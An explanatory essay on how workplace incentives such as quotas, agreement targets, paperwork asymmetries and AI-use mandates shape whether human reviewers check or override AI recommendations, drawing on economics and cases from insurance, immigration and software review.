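# Incentives for Challenging AI Recommendations: Rewarding Justified Dissent, Honest Uncertainty and Learning

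## What it means to challenge an AI recommendation, and what counts as an incentive

Incentives for challenging AI recommendations are the rewards, burdens and penalties that affect whether a person tests what an AI system proposes or accepts it untested. They matter wherever an organisation requires someone, here called a reviewer, to accept or reject a recommendation before it takes effect. A reviewer may be a loan officer confirming a credit decision, a doctor reading a suggested diagnosis or a claims handler signing off a payout. A challenge is any act that tests the recommendation, including checking it, questioning it, escalating it to a colleague or overriding it, which means deciding differently from the AI.

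Organisations add human reviewers to catch AI mistakes, but the results often disappoint. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Most attempts to fix this have focused on the AI system or the reviewer's thinking, through explanations, confidence scores, training and prompts to reconsider. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that this work has largely overlooked the workplace conditions surrounding the decision, including performance metrics, rewards and lines of accountability. For example, a reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of cases closed has a reason to approve the AI's recommendation, and a better explanation of the AI's reasoning doesn't remove that incentive.

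### Four outcomes of one decision

A reviewer can accept or override an AI recommendation, and the recommendation can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. Mishra and colleagues measured all four in an experiment with 240 people, each of whom judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. Participants saw photographs, specifications and the AI's verdict. Three automotive experts had decided the correct answers beforehand, and the researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time. The shares below are averages over the four versions of the screen tested.

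| | AI right (75% of decisions) | AI wrong (25% of decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | Correct acceptance: 54.2% | Uncaught error: 15.3% |
| Reviewer overrides | Wrongful override: 20.8% | Correct override: 9.7% |

Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of decisions, and about two in three of those overrides were mistakes. They were right about 64% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. This is a reason to be cautious about rewarding disagreement regardless of whether it is justified. However, the participants were amateurs, since the researchers excluded professional dealers and appraisers, and everyone received a flat £2.50 regardless of accuracy. Trained reviewers with something at stake might override better.

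The same experiment shows why overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well people challenge an AI. Accuracy rose from 61.8% with the plainest screen to 66.9% with the most detailed one, but only because participants agreed with the AI more often. They accepted more of the correct advice (77.4%, up from 67.8%) and overrode less of the wrong advice (35.4%, down from 43.8%). When an AI is right three times in four, agreeing with it more often raises accuracy even if people get no better at telling good advice from bad.

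Many researchers call the uncaught errors "overreliance" and the wrongful overrides "underreliance". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experimental studies and found ten that used the labels roughly this way. Another ten compared the final decision with what the person had thought before seeing the advice. The two approaches differ when the reviewer would have been wrong anyway, the AI is wrong too, and the error goes through. Under the simpler labelling this is overreliance, although the AI did not make the reviewer's judgment worse.

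The more useful definition compares the recommendation with the reviewer's own judgment. Overreliance, as Holstein and colleagues use the word, is accepting a recommendation when the reviewer's own judgment would have been better. Underreliance is rejecting a recommendation that was better; *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis. When the two judgments are about equally good, it hardly matters which one the reviewer follows.

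A bonus based only on outcomes partly rewards luck. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two loan applications that are identical in every recorded detail. The AI makes the same recommendation on both, but one borrower defaults and the other repays. Judged by outcome, relying on the AI was a mistake in one case and sensible in the other, though nobody could have told the cases apart. Fok and Weld propose judging reliance by whether the person or the AI could be expected to do better at the time. If a person is right 60% of the time and a system 99.999%, an unsure person who defers to the system has chosen well even on the rare occasion when it fails.

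Expected performance is harder to observe than outcomes. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed partly avoided this problem by asking people to decide before seeing the advice. Mishra and colleagues showed participants the task and the advice together, so their 15.3% of uncaught errors includes both errors caused by the AI and errors that participants would have made without it.

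Automation bias is a reviewer's tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, or to miss problems the machine does not flag. It causes harm in the cases in the "AI wrong" column. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes in full the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Following a wrong instruction is a commission error. Failing to notice a problem because no alert appeared is an omission error, which fits the table only if one treats the missing alert as a recommendation that all is well.

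*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), an experiment on prescribing software, found both kinds of error. Compared with a control condition that had no alert system, participants made 58.8% fewer prescribing errors when the software's alerts were correct and 86.6% more when the alerts were wrong or missing. They missed more errors when an alert they could have expected failed to appear than when there was no alert system. Omission errors were somewhat more common than commission errors, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of the three working conditions.

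### Four acts a reward can target

"Reward people for challenging the AI" could mean paying for any of several different acts, and they leave very different traces.

Checking a recommendation means opening the file, reading the evidence and reaching a view. With a good system, checking will usually end in agreement. This makes it hard to reward directly, because careful agreement looks the same in the decision log as an approval given without thought.

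Stating doubt means recording how sure one is. If a reviewer accepts a recommendation but notes a 60% chance that it is right, the organisation knows which decision to recheck. A form with only two buttons, accept and override, does not capture that information.

Overriding is the easiest act to count and the most dangerous to reward each time it happens. In the used-car experiment, a bonus for each override would have rewarded about two wrong decisions for every right one. That ratio doesn't include any extra overrides people would have made just to collect the bonus.

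Afterwards, the reviewer reports what was learned by writing down what the AI got wrong or why an override turned out to be a mistake. Most of the benefit goes to other people, such as colleagues who later meet similar cases and the team that maintains the system, so the reviewer has little personal reason to spend time on the report.

### Incentives other than the bonus

Pay and promotion are the obvious incentives, but anything that makes one choice easier, safer or more respectable than another is also an incentive. Organisations create many of these without thinking of them as incentives.

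An hourly case quota is an incentive against careful checking, because reviewers must make up the time on later cases. Paperwork discourages disagreement if an override needs a written justification and a manager's signature while an acceptance needs only a click, though the organisation perhaps never decided to discourage it. Blame can also be uneven. A reviewer who wrongly accepts a recommendation can point to the system, while one who wrongly overrides it made the mistake alone. Wrongly accepting is therefore the more comfortable position, even though the organisation may lose the same amount either way. Reputation can encourage or discourage challenges, since colleagues may know the same reviewer as someone who catches real errors or as someone who holds up the queue.

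These incentives all affect the reviewer at once, so a reviewer offered a new bonus for catching errors still responds to the quota, the paperwork and the risk of blame.

### Effort that nobody sees

Economists analyse situations of this kind as a principal-agent problem. A principal (here, the organisation) wants something done, and an agent (the reviewer) does it. The work costs the agent effort, and the principal cannot observe that effort. Bengt Holmström shared the Nobel prize in economics for his work on such contracts, and his prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), sets out the basic model. The principal sees a result

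*x* = *e* + *ε*

where *e* is the agent's effort and *ε* is everything the agent does not control, including luck and errors of measurement. The principal can pay only on what it sees, through some contract *s*(*x*). The agent then chooses the effort that gives the best balance between the expected value of that pay and a private cost *c*(*e*). Tying pay more tightly to *x* draws out more effort. It also makes the agent's income depend more on luck, which most people dislike and which the employer ends up paying for.

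Reviewing the output of a good AI system is a difficult case of this problem. If the system is nearly always right, a careful check and an unread approval nearly always lead to the same result, so *x* carries very little information about *e*. Under Holmström's informativeness principle, a further measure is worth adding to the contract if, and only if, it carries extra information about what the agent did. Unlike a tally of approvals, a record of whether the reviewer caught a recommendation that the organisation already knew was wrong meets this condition.

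Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, concludes that an organisation that needs vigilance has to reward it explicitly, because professional norms will not sustain attention to output that is almost always correct. The argument is about the economics of contracts. Conscientiousness surely helps sustain attention more in some jobs than in others, and a designer of incentives would be unwise to assume either that it is enough on its own or that it has no effect.

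### When the job has two parts

The basic model has one kind of effort, but a reviewer has at least two jobs: getting through the queue and getting the decisions right. Only the first is easy to measure. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) model this situation in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*.

Their opening example is a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill whatever was on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and writing and speaking skills. Factories have the same difficulty. When quality is harder to measure than volume, paying workers per piece raises output at the expense of quality. Even when inspectors can guarantee quality, workers may overuse and damage the shared machines.

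The mechanism takes only a few lines. Suppose a reviewer divides attention between closing cases, *t*₁, and checking them, *t*₂, and the strain depends only on the total, *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂). The employer pays

*w* = *b* + *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂

where *b* is a fixed salary, *x*₁ is the number of cases closed and *x*₂ is some indicator of careful checking. An extra minute is equally tiring wherever it goes, so the reviewer spends it where it earns more. To keep both activities alive, the employer has to make a minute of each pay about the same. If no usable indicator of checking exists, *p*₂ is zero, and any positive *p*₁ drains attention out of checking. If an indicator exists but is noisy, a large *p*₂ exposes the reviewer to a lot of luck, so the employer will want to keep it small, and then *p*₁ has to be small as well.

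From this Holmström and Milgrom derive the general result that the harder it is to measure one activity, the weaker the incentives should be on every other activity that competes with it for the same person's attention. In some cases the best contract is a plain salary with no performance pay. That can work because, in Holmström's version of the model, effort becomes burdensome only beyond some base level. A salaried reviewer will do that much work anyway and has no financial reason to neglect one half of the job, but a salary cannot buy effort beyond the base level.

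An employer therefore has two practical options that don't require a new bonus. The first is to weaken the rewards for competing tasks, which can encourage a task just as rewarding it directly can. Abolishing a bonus for speed therefore counts as an incentive to check. The second is to redesign jobs so that one person does the work that is easy to measure and another does the work that is hard to measure. Strong incentives for the first kind of work then don't draw effort away from the second.

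After 25 years on the subject, Holmström concluded that powerful financial incentives inside firms can be "very dysfunctional". He cites the American bank Wells Fargo, where some managers sold phony accounts to increase their bonuses. The theory assumes an agent who weighs little besides money and effort, and people who care about the customer will partly resist such incentives. But it still explains well the direction in which incentives push behavior.

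### An invented insurer

The following example illustrates these quantities with an invented insurer and invented figures. An AI system recommends how to settle claims, and ten reviewers accept or override each recommendation.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Reviewers | 10 |
| Recommendations per week, for the whole team | 1,000 |
| Share of recommendations that are wrong | 5% |
| Time for a quick approval | 1 minute |
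| Time for a proper check | 10 minutes |
| Cost of a reviewer's time | $1 a minute |
| Share of AI errors that a proper check catches | 80% |
| Share of correct recommendations that a proper check wrongly overturns | 2% |
| Cost of an uncaught error | $2,000 |
| Cost of a wrongful override | $500 |

The 80% is the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers detect. The 2% accounts for the mistakes that even careful people make, and an insurer that ignored it would overstate the value of checking. The reviewer does the tedious ten-minute check, but the insurer and its customers bear the losses from bad decisions. A real insurer could get the checking time from its own logs, but it would have to measure the 5%, the 80% and the 2%.

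## Finding what the present system rewards

The figures for the invented insurer cover its own gains and losses. An incentive audit records what the reviewer gains and loses from the same decisions. It should come before any new bonus, because dropping a bad target may be cheaper than paying people to resist it.

The auditor mainly looks for approval targets, which are measures that reward speed, volume, AI use or agreement with the AI. Managers usually adopt them to clear a backlog or to see some return on expensive software.

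### Auditing a reviewer's incentives

The auditor begins with the four outcomes of a decision and asks what happens to the reviewer after each one. Written policy is a poor guide here. It is better to take a few recent cases of each kind and trace what came back to the person who decided, which might be a complaint, a remark in an appraisal or nothing at all. At the insurer, the answers might look like this:

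| Outcome | Effect on the insurer | What happens to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | Pays the right amount | One more case towards the quota |
| Uncaught error | Loses $2,000 | One more case towards the quota; the error surfaces months later, if ever, and managers put it down to the software |
| Correct override | Avoids a $2,000 loss | One more case towards the quota, after extra time and paperwork |
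| Wrongful override | Loses $500 | The same extra work, and perhaps a complaint with the reviewer's name on it |

An uncaught error costs the insurer four times as much as a wrongful override, but the wrongful override is clearly worse for the reviewer. A correct override is the most valuable thing a reviewer can do, but it brings the reviewer only extra work.

The next step is to measure how long reviewers take to approve a recommendation without reading the file, to check it and agree, and to check it and override it. System logs record how long a file stayed open, but that can include time when the reviewer was at lunch, so the auditor should also watch a few reviewers work. Suppose that at the insurer, approving without reading takes one minute, checking and agreeing takes ten, and checking and overriding takes fifteen because an override needs a five-minute form.

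The auditor then counts the clicks, written reasons and signatures that each decision needs, and notes how long the reviewer has to change it. Next, the auditor reviews the quotas, dashboards, bonus rules and promotion criteria. The auditor should also ask reviewers in private which number their manager brings up most often, because it may not be the one in the written policy.

All of this makes it possible to calculate whether someone who checks properly can still meet the targets. Suppose the insurer gives each reviewer two hours a week to clear 100 recommendations. Approving all of them unread takes 100 minutes, which leaves 20. Each check that ends in agreement takes nine minutes longer than an unread approval, so the reviewer has time for two. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and a check catches 80% of errors, two randomly chosen checks a week will catch 0.08 errors, or about one every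 twelve weeks. Over those twelve weeks, the reviewer will receive about 60 wrong recommendations. A reviewer who checked every file would get through 12 of the 100. A reviewer who meets the targets can therefore make only two checks a week, whatever the insurer promises in its policy on human oversight.

### Targets for agreement

The most direct approval target penalises differences between a person's decisions and the AI's output. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, had such a target. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimated how many days an older patient would need in a nursing home after leaving hospital. Case managers assembled the medical records, ran the algorithm and decided whether to press for a longer stay. Physicians employed by the company made the final decision on payment.

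Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, obtained internal documents that set out the case managers' goals. In 2022 naviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the days the algorithm had projected. In 2023 it narrowed the margin to less than 1%. The company calculated this across all of a case manager's patients, so ten patients with a projected total of 100 days could stay a combined 101 days. If one of them needed six extra days, the other nine had to stay a total of five fewer days than projected.

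A case manager could therefore disagree with the algorithm about one patient, but not repeatedly in the same direction. If nH Predict underestimated the needs of a whole group of patients, the people best placed to notice would miss their target by saying so. The target made sense only if the algorithm was right on average, which human review might have tested.

Former employees told Ross and Herman that they could be disciplined, and possibly fired, for missing the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including length of stay, and for late paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload. Another case manager had 27 patients, and 40 in one recent week. Other former staff said managers questioned whether employees who repeatedly tried to exceed the predicted date needed retraining. Several of them thought the algorithm was a useful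 guide and objected only to how the company applied it.

UnitedHealth denied that naviHealth used the tool to deny care or gave employees incentives to use it that way. It said medical directors made adverse decisions based on Medicare's coverage criteria. A naviHealth spokesperson added that the 1% target was one of several measures and drew on company-wide data, and that the company did not judge employees on it alone.

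Even if much of this is true, the target could still have mattered. If a case manager never asks for an extension, the medical director has no request to consider, so pressure on case managers can affect a decision that formally belongs to the director. But the evidence consists of documents and interviews with a handful of former employees. It establishes that the target existed and that some people felt threatened by it, but not how many denials it caused.

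The reporting prompted a class action in November 2023. The plaintiffs claim that the insurer counted on only about 0.2% of policyholders appealing, Kelly reports in *Suit Accuses UnitedHealth of Using AI to Wrongfully Deny MA Care*. They also claim that over 90% of appealed denials are reversed, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Even if both figures are right, the reversal rate can't be taken as the algorithm's error rate, because the few people who appeal probably have unusually strong cases. In February 2025 a federal court in Minnesota dismissed several of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

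### Extra work for disagreeing

One real example of uneven paperwork comes from the UK Home Office, which uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what officials should do next about a migrant's case. A decision notice from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, quotes the Home Office describing the tool as a set of business rules that spares staff from searching for the next case to consider. The tool is simpler than most of what people now call AI, but an official still has to accept or reject its recommendations.

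The details of the form come from Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*. The campaign group obtained material about the tool from the Home Office after a year of freedom of information requests. Officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The training materials mention recommendations about deportation and bail conditions, so an official may have little time to reverse an acceptance that has serious consequences.

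There are good reasons to ask people to explain an override. The explanations may show where the tool goes wrong, and they discourage careless rejections, which the used-car experiment suggests are common. But people don't have to explain accepting a recommendation, so an official under pressure from the targets and backlogs that Privacy International also describes can save time by agreeing with the tool.

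The one-sided rule also leaves a poor record. Lawyers quoted by Privacy International said that officials sometimes accepted IPIC's recommendations without giving reasons, as one would expect when the form doesn't require them. Someone who reads such a file later can't tell whether the official studied the case.

Privacy International complained to the ICO about these points in August 2025 and accused the Home Office of using "design nudges" to encourage acceptance, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*. The Home Office has defended its use of AI in general terms. In October 2026, it responded to another group's report that also discussed IPIC by saying that AI does not replace human decisions and that trained specialists decide asylum claims, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*,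 which relays The Guardian's reporting.

Neither side's account settles how much the form matters. To find out, an auditor would need to know what share of recommendations officials accept, ideally before and after a small change to the form. The Home Office could ask officials for a one-line reason whether they accept or override a recommendation. Alternatively, it could let them override as quickly as they accept, and collect reasons afterwards for a sample of both.

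### Targets for speed and volume

Time records alone showed how little scrutiny doctors at the American insurer Cigna gave the claims they denied. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), a ProPublica investigation, described a system that flagged claims where the treatment did not match an approved diagnosis. Company doctors then signed off the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

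Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the figure shows that the doctors weren't checking individual cases. The denials may still have been right, since software may be quite good at spotting a mismatched code. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system speeds up payment for routine procedures and doesn't deny anybody care, because the review takes place after treatment.

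The timing alone doesn't explain why the doctors worked so fast. In a second ProPublica investigation, by Rucker and Armstrong in 2024, former Cigna medical director Debby Day said that managers scored doctors on productivity and threatened to fire her for being too slow. She reviewed recommendations from nurses, not software, but she faced the same choice between reading a file and clicking through. Cigna replied that it expects thorough and independent reviews and does not allow doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation.

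Cases like these have no comparison group, and the people involved might have decided the same way under a different system of pay. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) has better evidence. It compares how two groups of small-business loan officers changed after a large American bank moved one group from a fixed salary to pay based on the volume of loans they made and left the other on salary. Applications were much the same as before, but officers on volume pay became 31% more likely to approve a loan. Their loans were also 15% larger and 28% more likely to default.

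In the experiment, experienced professionals judged similar applications differently once approval paid more. The experiment didn't involve AI, so it can't show how volume pay interacts with a machine's recommendation. But a reviewer who can blame an AI recommendation would, if anything, find it easier to approve.

A deadline may have a similar effect even where nobody's pay depends on it. Under a 1992 law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects fees from drug companies and in return works to fixed deadlines for reviewing new drugs. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, and estimated that the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the deadline group. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate was very imprecise,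 with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8, and FDA staff disputed some of the underlying data. A 2012 analysis by Carpenter and other colleagues again found that approvals bunched before deadlines and that these drugs had more safety problems later. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Neither study was an experiment, and difficult applications may take longer to review and so end up close to the deadline.

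An auditor can easily run the same comparison on an organisation's own records. If reviewers override noticeably less often in the last hour before a quota falls due than earlier in the day, and the cases are similarly difficult, they are probably accepting some recommendations because of the quota.

### Targets for using AI

Some employers now reward the use of AI itself. In a September 2025 survey of 1,295 companies by AI Resume Builder, 58% required a certain number of employees to use AI tools. The consulting firm Accenture has tied eligibility for promotion to AI use, according to a leaked memo to senior staff described in IT Brew's *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI*. The article also cites a report that Meta's performance-review platform would evaluate developers on their AI usage. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company bases reviews on the impact people achieve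 with the tools, not on usage.

The Business Times' *Performance appraisals* reports a similar shift in a survey of 200 directors and senior managers in Singapore. Of these, 87% had already changed how they evaluate staff. Among those who had, 75% now rewarded how often somebody used AI, and 63% gave more weight to critical thinking (about 65% and 55% of all respondents). Many managers must have chosen both, so the survey doesn't show that companies are replacing one with the other. The results also call for some caution because monday.com, which sells workplace software, commissioned the survey. The company's regional vice-president nevertheless argued against rewarding frequency of use, saying that it makes adoption figures look healthy and leaves managers with more AI output to check.

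There is a reasonable case for encouraging employees to use AI, since those who never try a tool can't learn where it is useful. A security executive interviewed by IT Brew also liked mandates because they steer staff towards approved software. The problem arises when employers count that use. A researcher at Henley Business School told the BBC that once chatbot use becomes a performance measure, people use chatbots where there is no point. According to iDNES.cz, a Czech news site relaying the BBC's reporting in September 2026, the language-learning company Duolingo has dropped AI use from its appraisals and puts more weight on results. Amazon is starting to move in the same direction.

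Dropping the formal measure may not be enough. A senior employee at an American consulting firm told the BBC that nobody there had ordered staff to use AI, but that promotion slowed for people who didn't visibly use it. An auditor who read only the firm's written criteria would find nothing wrong, but would learn more by comparing the people it promoted with those it passed over.

A usage target doesn't have to discourage challenge. Somebody who asks an AI for a draft and discards it as poor has still used the AI, but whether the employer's count includes that use depends on what the software records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) counted developers as users of the coding tool Cursor in a given month if they had accepted at least one line of its code. That was sensible for research, but an employer who used the same count in appraisals would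 record a developer as not using AI if they tried Cursor every day and rejected all its code.

### Doubling output at a software company

He and colleagues studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced a "2×" mandate in June 2025 to double productivity within a year with the help of AI. The company measured progress in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer proposes. Merging it adds the changes to the product, normally after a colleague reviews them. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

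The company reached its target. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times the earlier level. Developers don't seem to have inflated the count by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median size grew from 35 lines to 61. Code review also changed a good deal over the same period.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
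|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Pull requests had more than tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by only half. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without a comment. This is close to what Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts when an employer counts one part of a job and not the other. An approval without a comment can still be careful, but reviewers with twice the load probably weren't reading everything as closely as before.

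The target does not explain all of this. Output barely moved when the company announced the mandate and rose as individual developers took up AI tools. The company also chose to route many changes through automated approval. The pressure on reviewers' time affected all the code, not just the AI-written changes. Comparing changes by the same author in the same month, He and colleagues found that AI-written ones were about as likely as others to get a human review, and drew about 9% more comments.

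Reviewers can also check very little where no employer sets a quota. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software projects, found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without any explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations working on AI. Pull requests with signs of AI authorship typically had a review rate about eight percentage points lower than the rest, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor. This suggests that a few prolific contributors produced much of the difference. An auditor who finds that reviewers are checking very little should look at the number of cases per reviewer as well as at pay and targets, because removing a quota won't help much if the number of cases keeps growing rapidly.

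The company's usual quality measures showed no sign of trouble. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat, slipping from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) fell slightly. The merge rate is weak evidence here because it records what reviewers and automated systems approved, so it would stay high if they became more lenient.

Reverts are more informative, since they happen after approval. If reviewers had started approving many changes that broke the product, developers would have had to undo them, and the revert rate should have jumped. The rate stayed flat, which He and colleagues reasonably treat as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also found that in the one or two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

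But developers can revert only the faults they notice. Suppose that 2% of 1,000 changes are faulty and developers notice half of the faults soon enough to undo them. They make 10 reverts, a rate of 1%. Now suppose output triples to 3,000 changes, 3% of them are faulty, and developers, who are reading less of the code, notice only a third of the faults. They make 30 reverts, so the rate is still 1%, but the number of unnoticed faults has risen from 10 to 60. These figures are invented, and nothing in the company's data shows that this happened, but the revert rate would look the same if it had.

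Reverts also miss faults that take months to appear and code that works but is hard to maintain, and developers often repair a fault without undoing the original change. Based on developers' use of AI in April 2026, He and colleagues estimated that bug fixes per developer at the company had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. This may be a concern, because they couldn't tell whether developers were clearing up old faults or fixing new ones that AI had introduced.

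Other organisations have measures like the revert rate. The hypothetical insurer might cite a steady number of customer complaints as proof that fast approval does no harm. But complaints mostly reveal underpayments, because very few customers report being paid too much.

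## Deciding which recommendations people should challenge

Removing an approval target gives reviewers more freedom to challenge recommendations but won't necessarily improve their decisions. If the AI is usually better than the reviewer, rewarding dissent will lower accuracy, because most of the extra overrides will replace right answers with wrong ones.

Suppose an AI system is right 95% of the time, and overriding a right recommendation is as harmful as accepting a wrong one. Before a reviewer looks at a case, the odds are 19 to 1 that the recommendation is right. An override makes sense only if the reviewer finds evidence that is more than 19 times as likely to appear when the AI is wrong as when it is right, and a vague feeling that something is off is rarely that strong.

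### A fact-checking experiment

Participants in the used-car experiment received a flat fee, so they may have had too little reason to try. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid for accuracy in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They recruited American adults online to judge whether statements about facts on Wikipedia were true. Each statement came with a link to a Google search and an estimate of the probability that it was true, derived from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance at $20 that rose with the accuracy of their own probability estimates.

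In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and got 73.5% right. They would have got 73.3% right by always following the AI. The two figures are close only because people did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others. When the AI put the probability that a statement was true at 50%, people got about 62% right, while following the AI would have been no better than tossing a coin. When the AI's estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better to follow it. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's estimate was 100% than when it was 50%.

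People departed from good advice mainly because they were overconfident. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. Paying for accuracy does little to reduce overconfidence, because overconfident people already think they are giving the right answer. Professionals may differ, since an earlier study by Agarwal and other colleagues found that radiologists judged their own abilities well but gave the AI too little weight.

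In the second stage, new participants tried several ways of dividing the work:

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide every case | No AI estimate for the statement | 68.9% |
| People decide every case | The AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest | Only the average estimate for the cases they receive | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest | The AI's estimate | 74.9% |

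The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and sent the uncertain ones to people. Their judgments made it 1.6 points more accurate than full automation. The policy also cut the average time people spent per statement by more than half, counting automated statements as taking no time. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain cases added just 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, because an estimate near 50% contains little information.

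AI systems have improved since the 2024 experiment. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, which correctly classified 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements when it could search the web. The best policy would now send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and its advantage over full automation would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. If people saw Sol's estimates and decided every case themselves, accuracy would be 83.0%, which is 3.4 points lower than with full automation. These predictions assume that people would respond to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's.

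### Evidence from hiring and other experiments

Older evidence from real workplaces also suggests that many overrides do harm. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a computerised test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. An algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could override the ratings. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a higher-rated applicant went without a job.

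Staff turnover was a serious problem for these firms, where the median worker left after 99 days. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6–7% less time. The available data on output per hour gave no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for more productive workers. Yellow and green applicants whom managers passed over for a red one, then hired in a later month, stayed 12–14% longer than the red one did.

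Hoffman and colleagues had no data on job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because green applicants turned the job down. Their controls reduce this problem but don't remove it. The managers also generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. In more complex jobs, a manager's own impressions may be worth more.

Experiments on many other tasks show a similar pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the analysis of 106 experiments that Mishra and colleagues cite, found that people working with AI scored on average 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone. The combination usually did worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger, but did better than either alone where people were stronger, according to the summary in *Confirmation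 bias* (2025).

The same team's update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers many more recent experiments. People with AI now outperform people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but they still fall 0.35 short of whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. This shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the margin of error includes the earlier figure, and results vary widely between studies.

Most of these experiments may underrate experienced reviewers. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 studies behind the 2024 figures and found that most gave participants few opportunities to learn, such as feedback on whether their answers were right. Studies that gave this feedback had somewhat better combined results, but this finding is tentative because no experiment in the comparison was designed to isolate the effect of feedback.

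### Where people add value

An organisation can't find the useful overrides by comparing average accuracy. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites a proof that a rule using only the overall accuracy of the person and the AI can't, in general, beat both. If an insurer knows only that its AI is right 95% of the time and its reviewers 90%, the best it can do is follow the AI every time. To do better, it needs to know which cases its reviewers are more likely than the AI to get right.

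One difference is that the reviewer may know something the AI doesn't. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, define the value of a piece of information, *v*, as the reduction in expected loss from making the best possible use of it. If *A* is the AI's information and *H* is the person's, the AI adds

*v*(*A* | *H*) = *v*(*A*, *H*) − *v*(*H*)

to what the person could achieve alone. To decide whether to involve a reviewer, an organisation needs the reverse, *v*(*A*, *H*) − *v*(*A*), which is what the person adds to the AI. This will often be small if the reviewer just rereads the file that the AI has already processed. A claims handler who phones the garage about a repair bill brings in new information.

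Shared information can also mislead the reviewer. Suppose the AI flags a claim because of an odd invoice. The reviewer notices the same invoice and treats it as independent confirmation, counting one piece of evidence twice. In the model by Amin and colleagues, high overlap makes this mistake so damaging that assisting people is never the best choice, and the best arrangement switches directly from people alone to AI alone as the AI improves. With little overlap, people assisted by AI do best at first, but the AI alone eventually overtakes them if it keeps improving and they don't get better at using it. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, Moehring suggested that developers could reduce overlap by training AI tools to concentrate on information that people aren't already using.

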